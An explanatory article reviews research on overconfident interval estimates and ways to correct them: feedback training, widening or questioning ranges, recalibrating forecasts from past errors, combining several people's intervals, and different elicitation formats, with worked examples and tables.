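The table puts these results on one scale. Its last two columns use the normal formula to compare the factor by which people widened their ranges, relative to their errors, with the factor they needed at the start.

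| Training | Stated level | Hit rate before | Hit rate after | Factor applied | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa, Business School students, one round | 98% | 61% | 77% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Alpert and Raiffa, students from other departments, one round | 98% | 79% | 91% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, four sessions | 98% | 61% | 88% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, four sessions, imaginary surveys | 98% | 50% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.4 |
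| Pickhardt and Wallace, five sessions | 98% | 68% | 80% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, six sessions | 98% | 54% | 76% | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Babadimas and colleagues, one round | 80% | 42% | 59% | 1.5 | 2.3 |

No group widened its ranges enough. The three groups that had a single round of feedback widened them by a factor of only 1.4 or 1.5. With heavier tails than a normal distribution, the numbers in both columns would be larger, and so would the gap between them.

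These are group averages, so some individuals may well have made their ranges too wide. But there is no sign that feedback, even with a plea to widen, generally has this effect on people's 80% or 98% ranges.

Seeing outcomes improves calibration less than being told that your intervals are too narrow. In another part of their work, Pickhardt and Wallace had 32 graduate students make forecasts throughout a production-planning game that simulated 17 days. The students saw events unfold, but their calibration did not improve. An expert who predicted attendance at two cinemas for over a year, and learned the true figure each time, improved only in the first few days.

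There are two plausible reasons for this. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people don't naturally group their past predictions by stated probability, and without doing that they can't notice that their 90% claims come true half the time. People also misremember what they predicted. Fischhoff and Beyth found in 1975 that people recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events that then happened, and lower ones to events that did not. Somebody who wants to learn from experience therefore has to write the ranges down and count how many contained the true value.

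In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel distinguish two kinds of feedback in their review of earlier work. Outcome feedback gives people the right answers and a total score, while performance feedback compares their results with what they should have expected. The review lists several studies in which performance feedback improved calibration, including a 2004 experiment by Bolger and Önkal-Atay, and two in which it did not. The evidence on outcome feedback is more mixed, and some of it suggests that people can overcorrect and become underconfident.

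Advice for practitioners still relies on this kind of exercise. Amstat News (2026), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, recommends practising with 90% intervals and reports that most people's intervals contain the true value only two or three times out of ten at first. One person it describes now averages 70% after practice, which is a big improvement, but his 90% intervals are still too narrow.

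### Experts who corrected too far

The strongest evidence that people can overcorrect for overconfidence comes from a study of people who knew about the bias. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, tested eight people who had read the research on calibration: themselves, two of their research assistants, and four other psychologists who had studied probability judgments.

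The experts answered 500 two-choice questions. Most asked which of two places had more people, such as Las Vegas or Miami. Others asked which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two events came first, such as the signing of the Magna Carta or the birth of Mohammed. For each answer, they gave a probability from 50% to 100% that they were right. Twelve people with no training and 15 who had received feedback over 3 or 11 sessions, several months to a year earlier, answered the same questions. The researchers asked the experts and the trained group to be as well calibrated as possible.

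The experts were right 75% of the time but only 68% confident on average, and all eight of them were underconfident. The untrained group was right 68% of the time and 74% confident, and 11 of its 12 members were overconfident. The trained group's confidence was closest to its accuracy, at 65% confident and 67% right, with five people overconfident and ten underconfident.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also calculated a calibration score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of right answers (lower is better). The experts scored 0.0100 and the untrained group 0.0118, a difference well within chance, so the experts had replaced one error with another of about the same size. The trained group scored 0.0055, which was reliably better than both.

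The experts were cautious at both ends of the scale. Untrained people said they were certain on 22% of the questions and were right on only 85% of those. The experts did better, claiming certainty on 8% and getting 97% of those right, and two of them never claimed certainty. But five of the experts also called 19% of the easier questions pure guesses and got 65% of those right.

The experts' greater knowledge explains only a small part of this result. People tend to be underconfident on questions they find easy, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that untrained people would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got about 78% right. By that trend, untrained people who got 75% right would still be about 2 points overconfident, while the experts were 7 points underconfident. Knowing about the bias therefore probably lowered the experts' confidence by about 9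 points, when 2 would have been enough.

No one had measured these eight people before they started studying calibration, so the shift is an inference. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff support it with older data from 19 employees of the research institute where they had worked. The 19 were similar psychologists and their assistants and secretaries. They knew nothing about calibration at the time and were severely overconfident.

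The experts adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the questions better than the other groups did. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff split the questions into easy and hard halves, measuring difficulty by the ratio between the two populations, distances or dates. For every 10 points by which a group's share of right answers rose from the hard half to the easy half, the experts' confidence rose by 6 points, the untrained group's by 3.7 and the trained group's by 3. Perfect sensitivity to difficulty would have meant a rise of 10. The trained group's good score may therefore be partly luck, because the test was about as hard as the questions they had trained on. The researchers estimate that this group would have done best on a test where they got 63% right. On a much easier test they would have looked underconfident, and on a harder one overconfident.

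Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued that readers who knew about both the bias and the overcorrection should be able to avoid both, and offered to score the first 40 readers who wanted to try. But readers could know about both errors without knowing how large a correction to make.

The test used two-choice questions, so its result does not transfer directly to intervals. Untrained people were overconfident by 6 points on this test, so a correction of about 9 points was too much. People's 90% intervals typically contain the true answer 30 to 60 points less often than they should, and the same correction would leave most of those intervals much too narrow.

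Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course that takes three to four hours and includes repeated tests with feedback. The course teaches that most people will not widen their ranges enough, so it tells them to start with extremely wide ranges and narrow them, using hypothetical bets as a guide. If people always move too little from their starting point, this is a clever instruction, because stopping too early leaves the range too wide instead of too narrow.

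Each test had 20 requests for 90% intervals and 20 two-choice questions, all about the populations of large urban areas. The analysts' intervals were too narrow before the course and better calibrated after it. On the two-choice questions, the analysts were underconfident before the course and more so after it. Analysts who improved a lot on one task were not especially likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident in general, without making them better at judging what they knew.

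The experiment had no comparison group. Most analysts took the second test within a few days of finishing, so it doesn't show how long the change lasts. But it fits the earlier results well. A general push toward caution helps where people are badly overconfident and hurts where they are not.

### Why admitting ignorance is not enough

The plea to Alpert and Raiffa's students was based on the assumption that people give narrow ranges because they won't admit what they don't know. Soll and colleagues tested this assumption in three experiments on everyday quantities such as commuting times. In the first two, participants divided probability among a few ranges.

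Their measure of overprecision starts with the range a person thinks most likely, then adds the second most likely, and so on. At each step it compares the total probability the person gave those ranges with the share of real cases that fall in them. In their example, an imaginary person guessing finishing times in the 2016 Boston Marathon gives a 38% chance to a time between five and six hours, but only 7.8% of runners finished in that range. The person gives their top two ranges together a 63% chance, but only 36.5% of runners finished in them. Averaged over all the steps, the person's probabilities are about 26 percentage points too high.

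They also used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the answers were. It is 0 if a person spreads probability evenly over the ranges and 1 if they put it all on one. A good answer should be less concentrated than the real distribution, to allow for the person's ignorance.

In the first experiment, 594 people answered questions on commutes, education, home prices, incomes and temperatures. Their answers had an average concentration of 0.435, slightly higher than the real distributions' 0.404, but they would have needed 0.238 to be calibrated. On average, they were overconfident by about 10 percentage points.

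The researchers told some of these people the true median, such as the median household income in Cleveland. This made their answers more accurate, so the concentration they needed for good calibration rose from 0.212 to 0.266. But they were about as confident as the people who did not know the median. The concentration of their answers was 0.433, compared with 0.437 for the others.

The second experiment made the lack of information harder to overlook. Some of the 672 participants learned the most common category for the first three questions and then read that they would no longer get this help. Others got help on just the last three questions, on all six, or on none. The researchers also asked for "confidence" instead of "chances", hoping to remind people of their own ignorance. Neither losing the help nor gaining it had a measurable effect on how widely people spread their answers.

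The most revealing experiment was the third, with 960 people who had passed a short maths test. One group estimated the share of a city's workers in the most common category of commuting time, whichever category that was. The other group picked the category they thought was most common and estimated the chance that a randomly chosen worker was in it. The second group's estimates should be lower, because they might pick the wrong category. But the answers were almost the same, at 42% for the first group and 41% for the second. The first group was nearly right, since the true average was 41%. The categories the second group picked contained only 28% of workers, so they were 13 points overconfident.

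Half of the participants in each group also rated how confident they were that they had picked, or could pick, the right category. This is close to asking people to admit what they don't know, and on average it made no difference. But people who were "not at all confident" about the category gave probabilities 14 points lower than the first group's estimates, which is the right direction, while people who were "extremely confident" gave probabilities 15 points higher. Those were too high, since even someone certain of the category should only match the first group's estimates.

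Soll and colleagues think that people average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them. Feeling sure about the category raises the answer, when at best it should leave it unchanged. So people know when they are ignorant and respond to it, but only those who feel very ignorant give reasonable numbers.

These experiments didn't tell anyone to widen their intervals, and the participants were online volunteers earning bonuses of less than a dollar, so the results don't show what a direct instruction would do. They do suggest that the part of Alpert and Raiffa's plea urging people to be honest about their ignorance was less useful, because it mostly reaches people who already feel unsure, and in the third experiment only people who were "not at all confident" had well-calibrated probabilities.

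## Stretching intervals after they have been given

If people allow too little for their own ignorance even when they are aware of it, an analyst can question them about the interval they gave, widen it and ask again, or correct it using a record of past errors.

### Questioning the range

Decision analysts commonly use two prompts when someone's range looks too narrow. With a counterfactual question, they ask the person to explain how the truth could lie outside the range. With a hypothetical bet, they offer a small win if the truth stays within one end of the range and a large loss if it lies beyond. Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016), in *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis*, tried both on 110 undergraduates in Turin.

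The students answered ten questions, such as what the area of Italy is. For each question, they first gave a lowest and a highest value between which they were "absolutely sure" the truth lay. Some students then gave their 10th, 50th and 90th fractiles. The others used the fixed-value method, in which the researchers chose three values inside each student's own range and the student gave the probability that the truth lay below each one.

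Students in the counterfactual groups who could explain how the truth might lie beyond one end of their range then had to move that end outward. Students in the betting groups imagined losing €100 if the truth was below their lowest value and winning €1 otherwise, and then the equivalent bet for their highest value. Anyone who puts the chance of losing below 1 in 101 should accept such a bet, so a student who was absolutely sure had no reason to refuse. Students who refused had to widen their range.

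Students revised at least one end of only 262 of the 824 distributions analysed (32%). Counterfactual questions led to more revisions than bets did. The truth fell outside the students' 90% ranges about half the time, and neither prompt reliably changed that. So few revisions could not have made much difference. Even if the students had revised a random third of their answers and every revision had captured the truth, the truth would still have fallen outside 34% of the ranges.

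The true hit rate was probably somewhat below 50%. The researchers excluded 107 answers as too extreme to be credible, because the lowest value was more than three times the truth or the highest was less than a third of it. Some of these may have been unit errors, but all were misses, and counting them lowers the hit rate from 50% to about 44%.

A last bet, on whether the truth lay above or below the student's median, had more effect. Students preferred one side in 395 of the 824 cases, so their stated median was not really their 50:50 point. When students had given the median directly, 106 of 180 revisions went towards the truth and 57 away from it. With the fixed-value method, where the researchers worked out the median from the student's probabilities, 95 went towards the truth and 96 away. Better centring is useful, but these students mainly needed wider ranges.

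### Enlarging the range and asking again

The 2016 experiment also suggests why the fixed-value method did little to help these students, although it had done better than asking for fractiles in two earlier studies. The students chose the lowest and highest values themselves, and the method only spread probability between them, so their intervals could not include a true value outside that range. Ferretti and colleagues concluded that someone else should set the ends of the range.

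In their later experiments, Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt automatically widened each person's initial range with a multiplier, then asked for the distribution again over the new range. Stretching did better than the two prompts in these experiments.

Suppose the San Diego visitor was absolutely sure that the university had between 10,000 and 24,000 students. Doubling the width gives 3,000 to 31,000. An interviewer using the fixed-value method then asks for the chance that the true number is below 5,800, 17,000 and 28,200, which are 10%, 50% and 90% of the way along the wider range. If the visitor answers 5%, 50% and 95%, her new 90% interval runs from 5,800 to 28,200. If she has good reason to be confident, she can answer 1%, 50% and 99%, and the 90% interval will be narrower.

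Asking again therefore lets people undo some of the stretch on questions they know well, which a multiplier alone does not, and this should reduce the risk of overcorrection. But people may treat the new range as a hint about the answer, a problem that Ferretti and colleagues raise for any range that comes from outside. Someone might put a 5% probability on values beyond 28,200 only because the interviewer mentioned that number.

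Stretching a range and keeping it stretched is a different procedure, and testing it requires recording how often the stretched ranges contain the true value.

### Correcting one expert from past answers

Clemen and Lichtendahl had such a record for the space debris expert. They estimated his multipliers first from his own 26 answers, and then from all 182 answers by the study's seven experts.

Adding the other six experts' answers made the estimates steadier. Based on the first expert's answers alone, there was a 32% chance that the right multiplier for the lower part of his range was below 1.5. With all seven experts included, there was almost no chance. The pooled model can also correct a new expert's fractiles. For example, it turns 400, 450 and 500 into 38, 417 and 1,202, a range nearly 12 times as wide.

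Clemen and Lichtendahl did not test their corrected ranges on later years, but they printed the first expert's 26 answers and the true counts, so a rough test is possible. Suppose an analyst used only the first 13 years, in which the expert's 90% ranges contained the truth four times, to correct the ranges for the other 13. The normal formula gives a multiplier of 4.2. The conformal method, which with 13 past answers and a 90% target uses the largest relative error so far, gives 6.1. The analyst could also ignore the expert and use the range between the lowest and highest counts in the first 13 years, 12 to 823.

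| Range for each of the last 13 years | Hits out of 13 | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the expert gave it | 4 | 205 | 4,200 |
| Expert's range, multiplied by 4.2 | 8 | 850 | 1,330 |
| Expert's range, multiplied by 6.1 and cut off at zero | 13 | 1,180 | 1,180 |
| Lowest to highest earlier count | 13 | 811 | 811 |

Either multiplier cuts the score by about 70% on cases that played no part in choosing it. The smaller multiplier still leaves five misses, all below the range, because the expert's medians were too high and this simple version does not move them.

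The earlier counts alone did better than any version of the expert's ranges. Stretching limited the damage from his overconfidence but could not add knowledge he lacked. This result covers only one expert over 13 years, and it might have been different with a better expert. The option in the last row is also unavailable when a quantity has no history, which is often why people ask an expert.

In that case the past answers have to come from other questions. Clemen and Lichtendahl suggest that an expert's answers to almanac questions might be used to correct the same expert's judgments on a specialist subject. The Adelaide experiment with petroleum students gives a rough idea of how well this could work. The multiplier calculated from the students' trivia answers was 2.3. By the normal formula, it would have raised their hit rate on petroleum questions from about 50% to about 88%, which is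 slightly above the 80% target but much closer to it than their original hit rate.

### Correcting forecasts from a long record

Epidemic forecasters can have hundreds of past forecasts of the same kind to learn from. In *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2022) corrected the forecasts of 27 models of flu-like illness in the United States. Every week, each model gave full probability distributions for the illness rate one to four weeks ahead, and for when the season would start, when it would peak and how high.

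The correction uses a record of the fractile at which the truth fell in each past forecast. These fractiles spread evenly between 0 and 100% if the model is calibrated and pile up at both ends if it is overconfident. The correction relabels the model's fractiles to match the record. If 25% of past truths fell below the model's 5th fractile, the value the model now gives as its 5th fractile becomes the 25th, and the new 5th fractile is lower. The correction can therefore widen one tail more than the other, shift the whole forecast, or narrow it if the model has been underconfident.

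A correction that follows the record exactly will also reproduce its chance variation. Rumack and colleagues therefore blended three versions: one that followed the record closely, one that fitted a smooth curve to it, and one that left the forecast unchanged. They weighted each version by how well it had done on other seasons.

To test the method, they held out one season at a time and corrected its forecasts using the eight others. They used only forecasts made within three weeks of the same time of year, because many models are too slow to follow an epidemic as it rises before the peak and as it falls afterwards. Pooling the ten regions and the country as a whole gave up to 616 past forecasts for each correction. The regions shared the same eight flu seasons, so these forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

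For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the correction improved nearly every model's log score, which rewards giving a higher probability to what happened. On average, the gain was about as large as the gain from forecasting a week closer to the event. The corrected forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated for all but two very poor models.

The correction was less reliable for the start and peak of the season, where it helped only about three-quarters of the models. Rumack and colleagues trace this to forecasts made late in the season. The peak has usually passed by then, and the models' forecasts of it are nearly certain and correct, which looks like underconfidence in the record. When the method uses that record to correct forecasts made earlier in the season, it wrongly makes them more confident. More past data would not have fixed this, because the data came from an easier situation.

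The method also depends on the forecaster continuing to forecast the same way. All 27 models used one fixed procedure for all nine seasons, but Gelman pointed out that people may already have started to widen their ranges.

A short record of past errors lets intervals adjust quickly but supports only modest confidence levels. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) describes an interval for each American county whose width depends on the largest normalized error in the past five days' predictions. If tomorrow's error is equally likely to hold any rank among the six errors, it will exceed the previous five one time in six, so the interval should have a hit rate of about 83%. In general, the largest of n past errors supports a confidence level of n ÷ (n + 1). A 90% interval needs at least nine past errors, a 95% interval 19 and a 98% interval 49.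 The assumption of equal likelihood fails when an epidemic suddenly speeds up, although errors from before the change soon drop out of a five-day window.

### Widening when measurements disagree

When several people have measured the same thing, physicists can choose a multiplier without any past record. The Particle Data Group (PDG), an international collaboration, averages published measurements of particle properties. These measurements sometimes disagree by more than their stated errors can explain, which suggests that at least one stated error is too small.

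The procedure in the PDG's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) starts with a weighted average that favours the more precise measurements. It then takes the gap between each measurement and the average, divides it by that measurement's stated error, squares the result and adds up the squares. If the stated errors are right, the total, called chi-squared, should be about N − 1 for N measurements. The multiplier, or scale factor, is

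S = √(chi-squared ÷ (N − 1)).

If S is 1 or less, the PDG does not change the error of the average. If S is moderately above 1, the PDG multiplies that error by S and keeps the average the same. Since nobody knows which experiments understated their errors, it assumes they all did so by the same factor. If the experiments disagree very strongly, the PDG may make an educated guess at the error or give no average.

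For example, suppose one experiment finds 10 ± 1 and another finds 12 ± 1. The average is 11, with an error of 0.71. Each measurement is one unit from the average, so chi-squared is 2, S is 1.41 and the scaled error is 1.0. The scaled interval runs from 10 to 12.

That result shows how little can be learned from two measurements. The PDG's errors are meant to give 68% intervals. If both errors are correct and normal, the rule still widens the interval about a third of the time, by chance, and raises the hit rate to 73%. If both errors are half as large as they should be, scaling raises the hit rate of the average's interval from 38% to 57%. If they are far too small, the rule nearly always stretches the interval so that it runs from one measurement to the other. It then contains the truth only about half the time, which is how often two unbiased measurements fall on opposite sides of it.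 More measurements make S more accurate, but a mistake that all the experiments share does not affect it.

The PDG gives no hit rate for its scaled errors. It plots how its averages have changed over the years and describes most of them as a dull progression towards greater precision around the first values, with some jumps well outside the quoted errors. It also warns that the outlying measurement is sometimes correct and the main body of the data wrong. The rule may suit particle physics better than most fields, since much of the error there is statistical and easy to estimate.

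The same reasoning applies to people. If two experts give 90% intervals that do not overlap, at least one of them must miss the true value, and an analyst can see this before anyone knows the answer.

### Combining several people's intervals

An analyst who has several people's intervals can use their disagreement to widen the final interval. Suppose the San Diego visitor and four other people give these ranges for the number of undergraduates, in thousands: 12 to 22, 15 to 17, 18 to 30, 14 to 19 and 16 to 20. The table shows four ways to combine them.

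| Rule | Combined range (thousands) | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Average the low ends and average the high ends | 15 to 21.6 | 6.6 |
| Take the median low end and the median high end | 15 to 20 | 5 |
| Take the lower quartile of the low ends and the upper quartile of the high ends | 14 to 22 | 8 |
| Envelope: take the lowest low end and the highest high end | 12 to 30 | 18 |

Averaging the ends of several people's intervals gives a range exactly as wide as the average person's, so it can raise the hit rate only by improving the centre. If people's errors were normal and independent, averaging the intervals of six people who each hit half the time would give a hit rate of 90%.

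Real groups do much worse than groups with independent errors would, which implies that people's errors are largely shared. Glaser, Langer and Weber collected 90% intervals from traders at a German bank and from finance students. Individually, they had hit rates of 33% on general knowledge questions and 22% on questions about economics and finance. If their errors had been independent, averaging the intervals of about 15 people on the first set and 35 on the second would have raised the hit rate to 90%. Averages and medians of up to 64 people stayed far below 90%.

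The envelope has the opposite problem. It misses only if everybody misses on the same side, so its hit rate rises quickly as the group grows. For the German traders and students, it reached 100% in large groups. In 2014, Gaba and colleagues found much the same with 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage firm, whose envelopes contained nearly every true value once 20 people contributed. The midpoints of those envelopes also moved further from the truth as more people were added, because a single wild guess can set an end of the range.

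The quartile rule avoids both extremes because it ignores the widest quarter of answers at each end. Soll and Klayman had asked students for 80% intervals on topics such as car prices and basketball results. Combining their intervals by averages, medians or a method that used whole distributions never produced a hit rate above 65%. The quartile rule reached 81.5% with groups of eight and 83% with groups of 16. Nearly all its gain came from the first four people. On the German data, its ranges stayed about the same width as the groups grew, while the envelopes kept widening. On two German questions scored with a version of the interval score, the quartile rule and the median did best, and the envelope got rapidly worse in larger groups.

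The quartile rule overcorrects when people are only slightly overconfident. Budescu and Du asked 63 business students to forecast share prices, and the students' 90% intervals contained the actual price 82% of the time. The hit rate rose above 90% for quartile ranges from groups of four or more, and reached 99.4% for envelopes from groups of eight. The median did best on these forecasts. So an analyst has to know roughly how overconfident the people are before choosing a rule, as with a multiplier.

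Averaging full distributions, unlike averaging intervals, adds width. If two forecasters give narrow distributions centred in different places, the average covers both places. The average of several well-calibrated forecasts is therefore usually too wide. Averaged probabilities for yes-or-no events similarly tend to be too close to 50%, so some forecasting tournaments push them towards 0% or 100%, which is called extremizing.

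Rumack and colleagues tested whether to combine the 27 flu models before or after correcting for past errors. Combining the models first and then correcting the combined forecast scored better than correcting each model and then combining them. Both scored better than the uncorrected combined forecast, though the gain was equivalent to only about two days of forecasting time, compared with about a week for the average single model.

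## Asking for fractiles, or for the probability of a fixed range

Stretching and combining both start from the ranges people give. An interviewer can also change the question so that people give better ranges to begin with. Two of the experiments Jon Baron listed in his reply to Gelman on Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science take this approach.

An interviewer can get an 80% interval from the San Diego visitor in three common ways. One is to ask for a range that she is 80% sure contains the number of undergraduates. Another is to ask separately for her 10th and 90th fractiles. The third is to propose a range, such as 13,000 to 21,000, and ask how likely it is to contain the true number. If she says 80%, that range is her 80% interval.

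Someone with a settled view of how likely each number is would give consistent answers however the question was asked. The ends of an 80% range might differ a little, because the range need not leave exactly 10% on each side. The hit rate over many questions should be the same, but in experiments it usually differs.

### A separate question for each end

In 2004, Soll and Klayman compared asking people for a range with asking for each fractile separately. People's 80% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time, while the intervals between their 10th and 90th fractiles contained it 57% of the time. By the normal formula, reaching 80% would require multiplying the width of the ranges by 2.5 and that of the fractile intervals by 1.6. Changing the question therefore improved calibration about as much as widening every range by half. Soll and Klayman attributed the improvement to the second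 search of memory that the extra question prompts.

They also asked how much of the shortfall was a real bias. A person whose ranges are the right width on average will still miss too often if the widths vary at random. Suppose half of someone's 80% ranges are half as wide as they should be and the rest are one and a half times as wide. Under a bell curve, the narrow ranges contain the true value 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%, or 71% overall. Multiplying every width by 1.34 would bring this back to 80%, but the ranges would then be a third wider on average than those of someone whose ranges were always the right width.

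To separate random variation in interval width from a general tendency to make intervals too narrow, Soll and Klayman divided the average error that people's intervals implied by the average error people made. Random variation largely cancels out in an average, so a ratio well below 1 means that the intervals are too narrow overall. For example, an 80% range that reaches 5,000 either side of its centre implies an average error of about 3,100 under a bell curve. If the person is off by 7,800 on average, the ratio is 0.4. Soll and Klayman found that random variation contributed to the misses, but that the main cause was intervals that were too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

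Separate questions do not always show an advantage. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked 103 people in Pittsburgh to predict the city's high temperature a month later, both as a 90% range and as 5th and 95th fractiles. Both methods had a hit rate of 74%. The fractiles were further apart on average, at 33°F against 24°F, but a few extreme answers caused much of that difference. Everybody answered in both formats, so some people may have carried their first answer over to the second. The true temperatures were also all between 67°F and 73°F, so the experiment amounts to a single question. It is weak evidence against Soll and Klayman's result, though it suggests that the gain from splitting the question can be small.

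### Judging a range instead of giving one

In 1978 Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards compared asking people for fractiles with the fixed-value method, in which the interviewer supplies the values and people give the probabilities. The 98% ranges of people who gave fractiles contained the truth 66% of the time. Other people gave probabilities or odds for fixed values, and the 98% ranges calculated from their answers contained the truth 95% of the time. For a group that gave odds on a logarithmic scale, the figure was 80%, so the kind of number people have to give also matters.

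The experimenters' values may have helped, because somebody who sees 10,000, 18,000 and 25,000 on a form learns roughly where a sensible answer might lie. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) found a much smaller advantage for fixed values over fixed probabilities. The study used a probability wheel, a disc whose coloured sector represents a given chance. Fixed values gave slightly but consistently more accurate fractiles and fewer contradictory answers. They were also a little faster, and most participants preferred them. AI researchers also give different forecasts in surveys when asked about fixed years than when asked about fixed probabilities.

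Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, avoided the problem of hints by taking the ranges from other participants. Twenty students each gave 120 ranges for the populations of countries, with stated levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. Another 20 students each received the ranges of one student in the first group and judged how likely each range was to contain the true population. These judges were overconfident by only about 10 percentage points, significantly less than the students who had produced the ranges. But when the judges then gave their own ranges for the same countries, they were about as overconfident as the students who had not judged any.

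In two further experiments, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that the overconfidence people showed when producing intervals almost disappeared when the same intervals were judged instead. They turned this into an adaptive method. It starts from a range around some value, which can be the person's own guess, somebody else's or a random number. The person says how likely the range is to contain the truth. If the answer is below the target probability, the next range is wider, and if it is above, the next range is narrower. This repeats until the answer matches the target.

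For example, the San Diego visitor might give her range of 12,000 to 22,000 a 60% chance. The interviewer then proposes 9,000 to 25,000, and she says 75%. At 6,000 to 28,000 she says 90%, and the procedure stops. Her range is now 2.2 times as wide, and she only had to judge each proposed range, not guess a multiplier.

The ranges from this method were less overprecise than ranges people gave directly. But Haran and colleagues report that the improvement disappeared when people went back to an ordinary range question, as it had for the judges in 2003, so people have to use the method every time to get the benefit. The question of whether a lasting improvement is possible partly motivated SPIES, which has people spread probability over every possible outcome.

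### The four-step question

Experts who advise on disease or wildlife often choose the confidence level for their own intervals. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) describes a four-step version in which an expert gives a realistic lowest value, a realistic highest value, a best guess, and then the chance that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. An analyst then stretches or shrinks the range to a common confidence level, such as 80%.

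The three studies by Speirs‐Bridge and colleagues involved 79 specialists in public health and ecology. The specialists' 80% intervals contained the true value 68% of the time on average, much better than in most earlier work. In the two studies that compared the methods, the four-step question reduced overconfidence more than asking for a range at an assigned confidence level. The estimated advantage was moderate, at 0.61 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the advantage could be tiny or very large.

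Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested a slightly modified version on 550 people recruited online. Some gave their best guess first and others gave it last. The order had no reliable effect on the intervals, although giving the range first is supposed to stop people from clinging to their best guess. The questions had percentages as answers, and the intervals were about 40 percentage points wide in either order. Hit rates at the 80% level were 65%, 67% and 62% in the three experiments. This counts against the idea that people's ranges are too narrow because they start from a best guess and adjust too little. Soll and Klayman had also found that the position of the best guess made no difference.

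The conversion to 80% explains a little of the remaining shortfall. Mandel and colleagues used a standard rule that multiplies each half of the range by 80 and divides by the person's stated confidence. Someone who is 60% sure gets a multiplier of 1.33, but the right multiplier under a bell curve is 1.52. Participants were about 74% sure on average, which gives multipliers of 1.08 and 1.14, so a better rule would have added only two or three percentage points to the hit rate. The scale also started at 50%, so nobody could report less confidence than that.

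### Small samples from memory

The same person seems well calibrated when judging the probability of a fixed range but badly overconfident when giving a range. In *The naïve intuitive statistician*, Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) attribute this difference to people recalling a few similar cases and treating them as if they were the whole population.

Suppose somebody has to estimate the population of Burma and remembers the populations of four other Asian countries. To give a 50% range, they take the 25th and 75th fractiles of those four, perhaps 25 and 60 million. But a small sample is usually less spread out than the distribution it comes from, and its centre is usually in the wrong place. If the four remembered cases came from a bell curve, the supposed 50% range would contain 39% of the distribution because of the reduced spread alone, and 34% once the misplaced centre is included.

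Judging the probability of a given range is easier than producing a range. The person recalls some countries and reports the share with populations between 25 and 60 million. The share in a random sample is right on average, even when the sample is small. Hansson and colleagues simulated this process with the real populations of 188 countries and found severe overconfidence when ranges were produced but very little when given ranges were judged, as in their experiment.

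The fixed-value method reduces overconfidence only if the person thinks of different cases the second time. Hansson and colleagues note that if the judge recalled the same countries as the person who gave the range, the two methods would be equally overconfident. That may be another reason why the fixed-value method helped the Turin students so little, since they were judging their own ranges.

The account also gives a rule for how much to widen. If the truth is equally likely to hold any rank among n remembered cases, it falls between the lowest and the highest with probability (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1). The multiplier in the last column is roughly what would turn that range into a 90% interval if the cases came from a bell curve.

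| Cases remembered | Chance that the truth lies between the lowest and highest | Multiplier for a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 67% | 2.0 |
| 7 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.3 |
| 19 | 90% | 1 |

With three remembered cases, the hit rate is still the familiar 50%, but the multiplier is 3.6 instead of the 2.44 from the normal formula. A few remembered cases sometimes lie very close together, and the resulting range then misses by many times its own width. Small samples can therefore produce heavy-tailed errors even when the quantities are normally distributed.

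There is some direct evidence that the samples are small. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2004), in *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints*, taught 26 people the incomes of 136 invented companies; half went through the list four times and half twice. The people with more training made better point estimates, but their intervals were no better calibrated. With 13 people in each group, a modest difference in calibration would be easy to miss. A remembered sample of five fitted both groups best. One reading is that people can hold only a few cases in mind at once, however many they have learned, which would help to explain why experts' intervals are so often too narrow. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) also found, in four experiments on point estimates, that people's answers were better predicted by assuming they drew a small sample when asked than by assuming they had stored the whole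 distribution.

The account is probably incomplete. People recall large and famous countries first rather than a random sample, and the judges in 2003 were still overconfident when the simulation predicted almost no overconfidence.

### The wish to be informative

Yaniv and Foster proposed a social explanation. People who ask for an estimate want one they can use, so a person giving a range trades away some accuracy to say something useful. A listener can also tell immediately that a range is too wide to be useful, but may not learn for months that a narrow one was wrong.

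In one experiment, people rewarded narrow ranges. They read two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, and learned that the true number was 159. About 90% thought the narrow estimate was better, although it was wrong.

Yaniv and Foster asked three groups 42 questions to see whether the same preference affects people who give ranges. One group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, choosing among scales with coarser or finer divisions. Another gave 95% intervals, and the third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error. The hit rate for the casual answers excludes the coarsest scale, which always contained the truth.

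| Kind of answer | Average of people's median widths | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Casual answer on a chosen scale | 11.4 | 46% |
| 95% interval | 13.2 | 43% |
| Best guess with a plus-or-minus error | 12.9 | 45% |

The differences in width were not statistically reliable. People who had to be 95% sure gave about the same ranges as people chatting to a friend, which suggests they mostly ignored the 95%.

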